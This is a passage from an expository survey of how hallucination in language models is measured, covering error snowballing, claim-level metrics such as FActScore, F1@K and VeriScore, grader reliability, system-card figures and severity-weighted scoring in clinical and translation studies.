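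Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from open models. A claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one, and this ratio rose with model size across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The dependence is modest in both sets of results, but it looks larger as a ratio than as a correlation. If one fact in ten is false, a correlation of 0.1 means that a false fact follows a false one about 19% of the time and a true one about 9% of the time. That ratio of about 2.1 is higher than any of Chakrabarti's. In the largest of these Qwen3 models, an unsupported claim follows an unsupported one about 50% of the time and a supported one 29% of the time, a correlation of about 0.2.

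Some of Chakrabarti's ratio may come from differences in topic difficulty rather than snowballing. Chakrabarti controls for difficulty by using only answers that contain both supported and unsupported claims, but this still leaves plenty of variation. Suppose half of these answers are on easy topics with 20% of claims unsupported, half are on hard topics with 80%, and the errors within each answer are independent. Across all the answers, an unsupported claim then follows an unsupported one 68% of the time and a supported one 32% of the time. The ratio is 2.1, even though no error has caused another.

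An intervention gives better evidence about causes. After an unsupported claim, Chakrabarti compared the model's token probabilities with those of a stronger model and lowered the probability of tokens where the two models' disagreement was far from average. Doing this only in the text between that claim and the next one prevented 21% to 60% of the follow-on errors. However, part of the improvement could come from the stronger model's knowledge, which influences which tokens remain likely.

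The title also needs a qualification. On one set of questions, Qwen3-32B's share of unsupported claims rose from 11% at the start of an answer to about 28% at the end, while the smallest model's rose from 63% to about 72%. Qwen3-32B deteriorated more, but it was far more accurate throughout.

#### Arithmetic, reasoning and research

The effect is stronger in tasks where each step builds on earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total. They replaced some of the models' past answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn. An answer counted as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, so carrying a wrong total forward does not by itself explain the drop. Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that reason at length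 before answering were largely unaffected.

Reasoning does not always protect a model from a mistaken draft. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models incorrect attempts at a problem and told them to check each attempt before solving the problem again. On mathematics problems, most of the open models lost between 10 and 20 percentage points of accuracy. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, one wrong draft cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18%, but GPT-5's only from 89% to 88%. Accuracy still fell on most tasks when the researchers labelled the draft as wrong. A wrong draft suggests a whole line of reasoning, so it can mislead a model more than an unrelated false date does.

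Deep-research agents, which search the web over many steps and then write a report, combine both kinds of work. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traces later errors to earlier ones that they appear to build on. In the systems from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of these earlier errors occurred in the first third of the process. But an early error is followed by more steps that could build on it, so some of this imbalance would appear even if errors arose evenly over time.

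#### How much the dependence matters

The calculations in this table show how correlation between neighbouring claims affects the yes/no verdict. Every model writes 20 claims per biography and averages one error.

| How the errors fall | Whole-response error rate |
|---|---|
| Exactly one in every biography | 100% |
| Independently, with each claim wrong 5% of the time | 64% |
| Correlation of 0.1 between neighbouring claims | 60% |
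| Correlation of 0.2 between neighbouring claims | 56% |
| None for half of the people, 10% of claims for the other half | 44% |
| Ten in one biography out of ten | 10% |

The correlated rows assume that each claim depends only on the one before it, which fits the GPT-4o results. Correlations of the size found there have little effect. Differences between people matter more, and the singleton-rate theorem gives a reason to expect them, since training data that never mentions a person contains no facts about that person. The same model can therefore have very different whole-response error rates on two benchmarks with different mixes of famous and obscure people, even if it averages one error per biography on both.

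## Counting false claims in long answers

Researchers usually measure hallucination in long answers by counting claims instead of giving each answer a single verdict. An evaluator splits the answer into claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, and drops those that nobody could check. The evaluator then looks for evidence, judges each remaining claim, and combines the judgements into a score.

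For example, suppose a model writes this about Ilse Varden, an invented chemist:

> Ilse Varden was a Norwegian chemist, born in Bergen in 1921. She studied in Oslo and taught at Uppsala from 1950 to 1978, where her students adored her. She wrote a textbook and won the Lindqvist Medal in 1964. She died in 1990.

This text contains 12 claims that someone could check: her nationality, profession, birthplace, birth year, place of study, employer, the years she started and left, the textbook, the medal, the year of the medal, and the year of her death. "She studied in Oslo" becomes "Ilse Varden studied in Oslo", because a search for "she" finds nothing useful. The remark about adoring students isn't counted. Suppose a reliable encyclopedia confirms all the claims except two dates, showing that Varden joined Uppsala in 1952 and won the medal in 1966. Ten claims are then true and two are false.

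### FActScore

The standard form of this procedure comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They call each claim an atomic fact, a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. The score of a single answer y is its precision:

**f(y) = (claims in y that the knowledge source supports) / (all claims in y).**

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers, excluding those on which it abstains. The biography of Varden scores 10/12, or 83%.

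The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because together they roughly meet these conditions. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same assumptions.

In the original study, Min and colleagues picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages and gave three systems the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name. The systems were InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine. InstructGPT drafted the list of claims for every biography, and paid annotators corrected it. Other annotators then compared each claim with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. This cost about $4 per biography.

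| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Claims per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Unsupported claims per biography | about 11 | about 11 | about 5 |
| Score without irrelevant claims | about 49% | about 65% | about 85% |

The last two rows are not in the paper but are rough estimates from its averages. ChatGPT scores 16 points higher than InstructGPT because its biographies contain more supported claims, but a typical biography from either model contains about 11 unsupported ones.

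All three systems did worse on obscure people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people who appear most often in training text to 16% for the rarest, which is the direction the singleton-rate theorem would suggest. PerplexityAI's score also fell by half, even though it uses search.

Claims later in a biography were also less accurate. Min and colleagues suggest that models learn basic facts such as nationality better because writers mention them more often, and that early errors may lead to later ones. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, a false first sentence had almost no effect on the rest of the biography, which favours the first explanation.

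Human checking is too expensive to repeat for every new model, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. They applied it to 500 biographies from each of 12 models, plus a set written by people. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT only 37. The smallest versions of two open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, both had a FActScore of about 40%, although Alpaca made about 17 claims per biography and Vicuna about 46. A typical Alpaca biography therefore had about seven supported claims and ten unsupported ones, while a typical Vicuna biography had about 18 and 27.

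### Adding recall

A model can raise its precision by leaving out all its low-confidence claims. Min and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, so they recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of claims alongside precision.

In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere included answer length in the score. Their benchmark, LongFact, has 2,280 prompts across 38 topics, all asking for detailed answers. Their checker, SAFE, uses a language model to split each answer into claims, make each claim self-contained, and drop irrelevant ones. For each remaining claim, the model sends queries to Google Search until it can decide whether the results support it.

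The score, F1@K, combines precision with a form of recall. Nobody can list every true fact about a topic, so the user chooses a number K of correct claims that a good answer should contain. If an answer has n claims and S of them are supported, precision is S/n and recall is S/K, up to a maximum of 1. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either of them is low. An answer with no supported claims scores zero. As long as S is between 1 and K, the formula simplifies to

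**F1@K = 2S / (n + K).**

A false claim therefore costs something, because it raises n, but leaving out a true claim usually costs more.

We can compare the long biography of Varden with two shorter ones. One is "Ilse Varden was a Norwegian chemist, born in Bergen in 1922", which has the wrong birth year. The other is the same sentence without the year.

| Answer | Claims | False claims | Precision | Whole-response verdict | F1@10 |
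|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long biography | 12 | 2 | 83% | Wrong | 0.91 |
| One sentence, wrong birth year | 4 | 1 | 75% | Wrong | 0.43 |
| One sentence, no birth year | 3 | 0 | 100% | Right | 0.46 |

The long biography has higher precision than the sentence with the wrong year, but it contains more false claims. Both receive the same whole-response verdict. Compared with the sentence without a year, the long biography does worse on every measure except F1@10, where its score is twice as high.

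That result depends on K. If three correct claims are enough, the short sentence has perfect recall and scores 1, while the long biography stays at 0.91. Wei and colleagues reported results at K = 64 and K = 178, which suit requests for long, detailed answers. Someone who wants to know what Varden did for a living would choose a much smaller K.

VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer published in 2024, adapts the method to text that mixes facts with advice, opinion or storytelling. It extracts only verifiable claims, and it gives the extracting model the surrounding sentences so that the model can tell what names and pronouns refer to. Song and colleagues found that a model's score on one type of task, such as biographies, does not necessarily predict its score on another, such as long answers to questions. This is a reason not to treat results on biographies as a general hallucination rate.

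The main drawback is speed, because every claim needs its own calls to a language model. VeriFastScore (2025) trains one small model to extract and judge all the claims in a response at once. It runs 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.94 across models but only 0.80 across individual responses. It is therefore safer for ranking models than for deciding whether a particular answer is reliable.

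### What counts as one claim

Precision depends on how the evaluator splits an answer into claims. The biography of Varden has 12 claims if every date counts separately. A coarser method might treat "taught at Uppsala from 1950 to 1978" as one claim instead of three, and "won the Lindqvist Medal in 1964" as one instead of two. That leaves nine claims, two of which are false, so precision falls from 83% to 78% although the text is the same.

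Whole sentences are even coarser units. In the FActScore data, a ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. Marking every mixed sentence as wrong has the same problem as giving the whole response a single verdict, on a smaller scale. The label "partly supported" is vague, and annotators may disagree about when it applies.

Trivial claims, by contrast, raise the score. If the splitter or the model adds eight statements such as "Ilse Varden was a person" and "Ilse Varden was a scientist", the biography has 18 true claims out of 20, and its precision rises to 90%. F1@K is even more vulnerable, since trivial claims also count towards recall. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues showed that repeated or obvious claims can inflate FActScore and similar measures. Their remedy, Core, selects informative claims that don't repeat each other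 before scoring. Choosing a rule for how informative a claim is still requires some judgement.

#### Claims that nobody can check

An evaluator also has to decide how to treat claims that are irrelevant or can't be verified. In the FActScore study, annotators labelled some claims irrelevant because they depended on something unsupported. If a model invents a medal, for example, a claim about how often the committee awards it is irrelevant. Other irrelevant claims came from PerplexityAI, which copied search results that had little to do with the person it was describing.

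The published scores match the share of all claims that are supported, including irrelevant ones, so an irrelevant claim lowers the score as much as a false one. Leaving out irrelevant claims raises the scores by about 7 points for InstructGPT, 6 for ChatGPT and 14 for PerplexityAI. For PerplexityAI, this nearly halves the apparent error rate, from 28.5% to about 15%.

Some graders can also label a claim "unsure". If a grader marks 90 claims true, 4 false and 6 unsure, the claim error rate is 4% over all claims, 4.3% over the claims marked true or false, or 10% if unsure claims count as errors.

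#### Averages over answers and over claims

FActScore averages the precision of each answer, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. Another option is to pool all the claims. Suppose one answer has five claims, all true, and another has 45, of which nine are false. The average precision is 90%, but only 82% of the claims are true. Models are often less accurate when they write more, so pooling tends to give the lower figure.

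### Unsupported, false and misleading claims

A claim without support in Wikipedia may still be true. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and sorted them by cause.

| Why annotators marked the claim unsupported | Claims |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia contradicts it | 13 |
| Wikipedia would probably mention it if it were true, but doesn't | 7 |
| It is subjective, often copied from a quotation | 5 |
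| The annotator made a mistake | 3 |
| It is irrelevant | 1 |
| Wikipedia is inconsistent | 1 |

Only 13 of the 30 are clear contradictions, such as a claim that the pitcher Eric Hacker won an award for the year when he had won it for the week. A claim's absence from a source is weaker evidence that it is false. For example, PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's films, but neither the film's page nor hers mentions the other. The claim is doubtful, but a small role could be missing from both pages. The sample is too small for precise percentages, but it suggests that the share of unsupported claims can be well above the claim error rate, at least for a system that copies from the web.

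Conversely, an answer can pass every check and still mislead. Suppose a biography states that Varden left Uppsala in 1978 and that the university dismissed several chemists for fraud that year. If both claims are true, precision is 100%, even if she retired. Together the claims imply that she was dismissed for fraud, but splitting the text into separate claims removes that implication.

In 2025, Zheng, Lapata and Pan built a benchmark of such cases, MontageLie, by rearranging true statements into deceptive stories. They tested checkers that read the whole text and checkers that split it into claims. None scored above 65% on a measure of separating truthful versions from deceptive ones, where guessing scores 50%. Chiang and Lee (2024) describe a related failure, in which a model merges two people with the same name into one biography. Each claim is true of one of them, so the biography can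 score highly on FActScore even though the person it describes doesn't exist.

Omissions can mislead too. Min and colleagues quote a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but describes her exclusion from the succession without mentioning how she returned to it. If K were large, F1@K would give the biography low recall, but only because it is short. Adding a trivial true fact, such as her favourite food, would raise the score as much as adding the missing event.

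### How far to trust the judges

Even trained annotators don't always agree on how to label a claim. When two of them labelled the same biographies for FActScore, they gave the same label to 96% of InstructGPT's claims, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's. Agreement was lowest for PerplexityAI, the most accurate of the three systems, perhaps because its errors were less obvious.

Automatic judges are much more accurate when given evidence. Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether each claim was true without giving it a source. It rated 82% of InstructGPT's claims as supported, while human annotators found 42.5% supported. When they gave ChatGPT passages from Wikipedia, its estimate fell to 48%.

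The best automatic method came within two points of the human score for each system, but an estimate of the average can be right even when many individual judgements are wrong, as long as the mistakes cancel. Labelling claims by coin toss gives every system a score of 50%, which is within nine points of the human score for both InstructGPT and ChatGPT. One of the better estimators, built on an early LLaMA model, was less accurate than ChatGPT at judging individual claims but closer to the human score on average, because it wrongly accepted about as many claims as it wrongly rejected. Its score for PerplexityAI was still about ten points too low, so an evaluator that works on one model's writing may not work on another's.

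Wei and colleagues found that SAFE's labels matched those of the FActScore annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. They examined 100 of the disagreements themselves and judged SAFE correct in 76. This suggests that human labels are imperfect too, especially since SAFE could search the whole web while the annotators used only Wikipedia.

A grader's errors matter most when the model makes few errors. Suppose a grader misses 30% of false claims and wrongly flags 2% of true ones. If 12% of one model's claims are false and 4% of another's are, the measured rates are 10.2% and 4.7%, so a threefold difference appears to be about twofold. If only 0.5% of a model's claims are false, the measured rate is 2.3%, and most of the flagged claims are actually true.

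### Figures from OpenAI's system cards

Developers publish system cards, reports on a model's safety and behaviour, when they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is useful because it applies several measures to the same conversations. OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT use, let the models browse the web, and had a language model with web access look for major and minor factual errors. The chart that OpenAI published with it gives these results for two GPT-5 models and their predecessors:

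| Model | False claims | Responses with a major false claim | Correct claims per response | False claims per response (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |

The last column assumes that the percentage of false claims is a share of all claims pooled across responses. For gpt-5-thinking, an average of 7.2 correct claims per response is 95.5% of the total, so an average response has about 7.54 claims, of which 0.34 are false.

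In the table, o3 has a slightly lower share of false claims than GPT-4o, but it makes more claims, so it has more false claims per response and more responses with a major error. The difference in share is too small to mean much alone, but the reversal shows that which of two real models looks better can depend on the measure.

Gpt-5-thinking is much more accurate than o3 on every measure of error, but it averages about half a correct claim fewer per response. Which model would score higher on F1@K depends on K. If every response is treated as average, gpt-5-thinking leads at K = 8, by 0.93 to 0.92, and o3 leads at K = 20, by 0.53 to 0.52, with the order changing at about K = 11. This is a rough calculation, since F1@K applies to individual responses and their lengths vary.

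#### Major errors and all errors

The first two columns measure different things, so neither can be derived from the other. The share of false claims includes minor errors, while the share of responses includes only responses with a major error. The two figures for gpt-5-thinking are close only by coincidence.

Suppose the model writes 1,000 responses with 7,540 claims, of which 340 are false. In one scenario, each false claim is in a different response, and 48 of the false claims are major errors. In another, all 340 are major errors, and they fall in 48 responses, about seven in each. Both scenarios give 4.5% false claims and 4.8% of responses with a major error. But 34% of responses contain at least one false claim in the first scenario, compared with 4.8% in the second. If errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain one.

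The share of false claims doesn't determine the rate of major errors either. The share of responses with a major error could be anywhere from 0%, if all 340 errors were minor, to 34%, if all were major and each was in a different response. Narrowing this range would require knowing how many errors are major and how they are distributed across responses, neither of which is in the published figures.

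The whole-response error rate in the theorem by Kalai and colleagues counts every response that contains a falsehood, so the 4.8% is not an estimate of it. That rate could be several times higher for gpt-5-thinking on these conversations.

#### The grader

OpenAI had people check claims that the grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader's verdicts 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

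The 25% disagreement rate is larger than any error rate in the table's first column. If the people had checked a typical sample, the grader would have flagged at most about 13% of it, so the people would have to have rejected at least another 12% that the grader accepted. It seems more likely that the sample contained an unusually large share of flagged claims. The 75% would then mostly measure agreement on difficult cases. Either way, the large differences between models are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

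OpenAI also tested its models on open-ended questions from LongFact and requests for biographies from FActScore. The grader, o3, listed the relevant claims in each response, then searched the web to check them in batches of ten, marking each claim true, false or unsure. Each batch included the full prompt and response, which gave o3 the context to resolve pronouns. Both with and without browsing, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. Because o3 also graded its own answers, and a model may miss errors that it would make itself, the comparison could understate the improvement. OpenAI reported only claim error rates for these prompts and did not use the recall component that LongFact was designed to supply.

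#### The 2026 cards

Later cards changed both the prompts and the measures.

| Model and date | Prompts | Claims | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Typical ChatGPT conversations | Any error | At least one major error |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Typical ChatGPT conversations | Any error | At least one major error |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Conversations in which users had reported errors | Any error | Any error |
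| GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, August 2026 | Fact-heavy, user-reported and high-stakes conversations | Any error | Any error |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Conversations in which users had reported errors | Not listed | Any error; repeat of the reported error |

The figures therefore don't form a single series. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five fields, including law, finance and current news, when it could browse. The grader can only rarely have flagged true claims by mistake, because those would count towards the 1%, but it could have missed many false claims.

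A model's claims can become more accurate without a similar drop in the share of responses that contain an error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on conversations users had flagged for errors, GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

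The 23% is ambiguous. Read literally, it implies that fewer than 82% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, since otherwise more than 100% of GPT-5.5's would be. It may instead mean that the share of false claims fell by 23%, in which case the explanation works with plausible numbers. Suppose the older model makes ten claims per response, each with an independent 10% chance of being false, so 65% of its responses contain an error. If the chance falls to 7.7% and the new model makes about 12.5 claims per response, 63% of its responses contain an error, a relative drop of 3%. The average response then has about 2.5 more correct claims, while the average number of false claims barely changes, from 1.0 to 0.96.

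The August 2026 update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), covers the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. GPT-5.6 Sol reduced factual error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets of prompts. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna reduced them by more than 60% on difficult medical, legal and financial questions and by about 30% on the other two sets. OpenAI chose these prompts because models are likely to fail on them, so the absolute rates are weak evidence of how often the models make errors in ordinary use.

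For its next generation of models, OpenAI moved towards judging each response as a whole. The hallucination test in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures whether a response contains any error and whether it repeats the particular error that a user had reported. GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and is significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones, with the largest gains when the model has little time to reason. OpenAI reports similar improvements for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna over their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

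Unlike claim counting, checking for a reported error doesn't require the evaluator to split the response into claims or choose a denominator, and it tests for an error that somebody cared enough to report. But a model can also pass by leaving the subject out, and the test misses falsehoods that users believed. The any-error measure includes those if the grader spots them, but like any whole-response error rate, it tends to rise with the length of the response. When the rate falls, readers need the claim error rate or the number of claims to tell whether the model became more accurate or wrote less.

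## Weighing errors by seriousness and certainty

A count of false claims gives a wrong middle name the same weight as an invented criminal conviction, and so does the theory. Kalai and colleagues therefore call their own three categories (correct, incorrect and "I don't know") a "false trichotomy". A birthday wrong by one day counts the same as one wrong by six months, and a guess given with a warning does not clearly fit any of the categories.

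Kalai and colleagues don't account for the size of errors, but their theory is easy to extend to do so. The bound requires only that the training distribution gives the set E zero probability, so we can move slight errors from E into V with the valid answers. Suppose that a date within 30 days of the right birthday is a slight error and that the other 304 wrong dates are serious. V then has 61 members and E has 304. A model that picks any of the 365 dates at random gives each a probability below the new threshold of 1/304, so m is 1/2 and δ is zero. The lower bound on the rate of serious errors is 1 − 61/304, or 79.9%, and the true rate is 83.3%.

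If the penalty is one point for a slight error and five for a serious one, the average penalty is the rate of all errors plus four times the rate of serious errors. Adding the bounds on these two terms gives at least 4.19 points per answer, compared with a true average of 4.33. The method therefore works for errors of different seriousness, but someone has to define the grades and assign the points.

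### A weighted sum

Most graded scores have the same general form. For an answer with n claims,

**loss = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ,**

where eᵢ is the error in claim i and wᵢ is its weight. In the simplest case, eᵢ is 1 for a false claim and 0 for a true one. If every weight is 1, the loss is the number of false claims. An important fact that the answer leaves out can enter as an extra term. The whole-response verdict doesn't fit this form, because it takes the largest eᵢ instead of the sum.

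Suppose two models write equally long biographies of Ilse Varden, the invented chemist. Model A gets her middle name wrong, says she joined Uppsala a year earlier than she did, and dates her medal two years too early. Model B gets all of this right but falsely adds that a court convicted her of fraud.

| Weighting | Loss for model A | Loss for model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every error 1 | 3 | 1 | B |
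| Slight error 1, serious error 5 | 3 | 5 | A |

The ranking changes when a serious error weighs three times as much as a slight one. Few readers would prefer model B's biography, so equal weights seem wrong here. But the example gives no basis for choosing between a weight of 5 and a weight of 50, and that choice could decide the ranking if the error were less extreme than a false conviction.

### Mild, moderate and alarming

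In *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues made an early attempt to grade hallucinations by seriousness. They prompted 15 models with *New York Times* tweets and with false claims from the fact-checking site Politifact, and collected 75,000 passages. On their three-degree scale, a mild hallucination has a superficial impact, a moderate one introduces facts that are fictitious or tangential to the topic, and an alarming one adds information that departs radically from the topic of the prompt.

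The first of these definitions concerns impact, while the third concerns relevance. According to the appendix, annotators also judged extent, as the percentage of hallucination in a sentence. The label "alarming" therefore covers both a claim that the Eiffel Tower commemorates a "European Civil War" instead of the French Revolution and an elaborate account of a wedding between Kamala Harris and Elon Musk. The wedding story is more serious because it makes false statements about living people.

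Rawte and colleagues also leave the degrees out of the index they use to rank models. The formula takes the total number of hallucinated sentences and subtracts the kinds they consider worse, such as detailed and persuasive stories built on a false prompt. If two models had the same total, the one with more of these worse sentences would therefore get a lower score, at least before a final adjustment for rank. The scheme is less useful as a measure than as a record of an early idea.

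### Major and minor errors in clinical notes

Medicine has a clearer test of seriousness, which is whether an error could change a patient's care. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, a study of GPT-4, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check 450 notes of primary-care consultations. Two doctors compared every sentence of a note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. The doctors also looked for omissions, meaning clinically relevant sentences in the transcript that the note did not reflect.

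| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (16.7% of errors) |
| Major errors per note (calculated) | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was much more likely than an omission to be major, but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for more than three quarters of all major errors. That share may be somewhat inflated, since a patient can mention the same symptom in several sentences of a transcript, but a score that counted only false statements would still miss a large part of the danger.

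Counting omissions also changed which prompt looked best. One prompt led to 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions in 25 notes. Another led to 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. Clinicians' own notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions, so the comparison between clinicians and the model also depends on whether omissions are counted.

Asgari and colleagues then graded the major errors on a grid borrowed from the safety assessment of medical devices. The grid combines five levels of harm, from a minor injury or inconvenience to the deaths of several patients, with five levels of likelihood to give a risk. This comes closer to expected harm than a split into major and minor, but the levels are coarse. An error that occurs in 11% of notes gets the same likelihood level as one that occurs in 59%. Two authors assigned the harm scores, and all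 the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product they were testing.

#### Five scribes, two rankings

In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) compared five products that listen to a consultation and draft the note. They played recordings of 14 simulated consultations to each product and checked its notes against a list of key facts for each case. Two clinicians rated the potential harm of every error, including omissions, on a scale that goes up to 4 for a potentially fatal error. The weighted score is the sum of these ratings divided by the number of key facts.

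| Product | Key facts wrong or missing | Weighted harm (0 to 4) | Harm per error (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| B | 23.2% | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| C | 22.1% | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| D | 23.3% | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| E | 46.1% | 0.45 | 0.98 |

Product A made the fewest errors, but product C had the lowest weighted harm because its errors were less serious on average. The differences in weighted harm among the first four products were not statistically significant, so C's lower score is no reason to buy it instead of A. The result does show that the reversal in the Varden example can happen with real systems. Product E was worst on both measures.

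These averages can hide rare, dangerous errors. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 emergency visits, found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. Anderson and colleagues found a similar pattern, but rated one error among hundreds as potentially fatal. A doctor treating a patient with pneumonia and sepsis had ordered immediate admission and an intravenous antibiotic. In Product E's note, admission would be considered and antibiotics would start only if tests confirmed an infection. On the weighted score, this error counts as much as four errors rated 1, the rating for a low potential for harm. The scale ranks harms sensibly, but that isn't enough to justify adding its numbers.

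The grades and the counts sometimes agree. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, a system of several cooperating models had a hallucination rate of 20.6%, compared with 33.6% for a single model. It also omitted less and had a higher average safety score (4.01 versus 3.70). But studies rarely check for harm. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for research on medical summaries, a review of 30 such studies found only one that analysed the possible harm to patients from a model's errors.

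### A scale that includes garbled text

Researchers in machine translation have gone further than most in agreeing on weights. Their scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics or MQM, asks professional translators to mark each error in a translation and to give it a type and a severity. In 2021, Freitag and colleagues at Google published a version with these weights:

| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
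| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Non-translation | 25 |

The last category is for a passage so garbled, or so unrelated to the original, that the translator cannot pick out separate errors. The translator marks the whole passage once, for a score of 25. This is also the worst score a passage can get from separate errors, since translators mark at most five per passage. MQM thus puts nonsense at the bottom of the same scale as ordinary errors.

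That order suits translation, where a reader learns nothing from a garbled passage. It suits factual answers less well, since readers notice nonsense more easily than a fluent falsehood. Under MQM, a translation that reverses the meaning of one contract clause could lose 5 points and a garbled one 25, although the first could do far more damage. An evaluator who wanted a similar scale for hallucinations might put nonsense near the middle, at least where people read the output.

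Freitag and colleagues tried several combinations of weights and chose one that kept the ranking of translation systems stable when they resampled the test passages. This is a sensible way to design a metric, but they did not derive the weights from harm, so their choice gives no reason to think that a major error is five times as bad as a minor one.

By contrast, an unweighted count can treat an entirely nonsensical answer as equal to one wrong date. In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) marked the false parts of 1,789 hallucinated answers to questions in Arabic. When a whole answer was nonsensical or irrelevant, they marked all of it as a single error. Such cases made up 1.5% of the 2,419 errors.

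### How much is false, and by how much

Marking the false words in an answer measures how much text an error covers, not how serious it is. In the Mu-SHROOM task, a 2025 competition covering 14 languages, several annotators highlighted the parts of a model's answer that they considered hallucinated. The share of annotators who highlighted a character became its soft label. Suppose three people read "won the Lindqvist Medal in 1964", where the year is wrong. If all three highlight "1964" and one also highlights "in", the characters in the year each get a soft label of 1 and those in the preposition get 1/3. Systems had to predict both the soft labels and which characters a majority had highlighted.

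Soft labels preserve disagreement that a majority vote would discard, but they don't show what the annotators disagreed about. One annotator may doubt that a claim is false, while another accepts that it is false but marks its boundaries differently. Neither kind of disagreement has much to do with how serious an error is, since everyone can agree on a trivial one. In *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a team from Central China Normal University imitated the crowd of annotators by giving several language models different roles. The team suggested that a future scheme account for the severity of different hallucinations and handle disagreement better.

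The length of a false passage is also a poor guide to its importance. In an example from Bekhouche and colleagues, a model was asked which chapter of the Qur'an has two places for prostration. It named the right chapter but gave the verses as 18 and 29 instead of 18 and 77. The false part is only two of the answer's 26 characters (8%), but half of the verse references are wrong.

When an answer is a number, an evaluator can measure its distance from the truth and so separate a near miss from a wild guess, which a yes/no judgement can't do. One simple rule is to divide the distance by a chosen tolerance and cap the resulting error e at 1. With a tolerance of ten years, a birth year of 1922 for Varden, who was born in 1921, has an error of 0.1, while 1821 has an error of 1.

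The tolerance has to suit the kind of number. A verse reference is a label, so verse 76 would be no more useful than verse 29 to someone looking for verse 77. Using relative error does not solve the problem, because the result depends on which quantity is compared. In an example from Rawte and colleagues, a model wrote that Twitter was cutting 8% of its workforce, or roughly 600 people, when the true figures were about 10% and 200 people. The percentage is a fifth too low and the headcount is three times the true figure, though both describe the same layoffs.

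### How firmly an answer states a falsehood

A false claim is more misleading when it is stated firmly. *Tone Matters* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, measures both how often a model invents something and how strongly it commits to the invention, at five levels of prompt forcefulness. From the first level to the second, all the models moved from hedging to firmer statements. At the highest level, two Qwen models still asserted their inventions firmly, while a third model, MiniCPM-V 2.6, had become less assertive. This second score is called "severity", but it measures confidence, so a firm claim about the colour of a hat would score higher than a hesitant one about a weapon.

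When an answer states its confidence as a number, the evaluator can score it directly. The Brier score, which meteorologists have used since the 1950s, takes the squared difference between the stated confidence c and the outcome a, where a is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

**e = (c − a)².**

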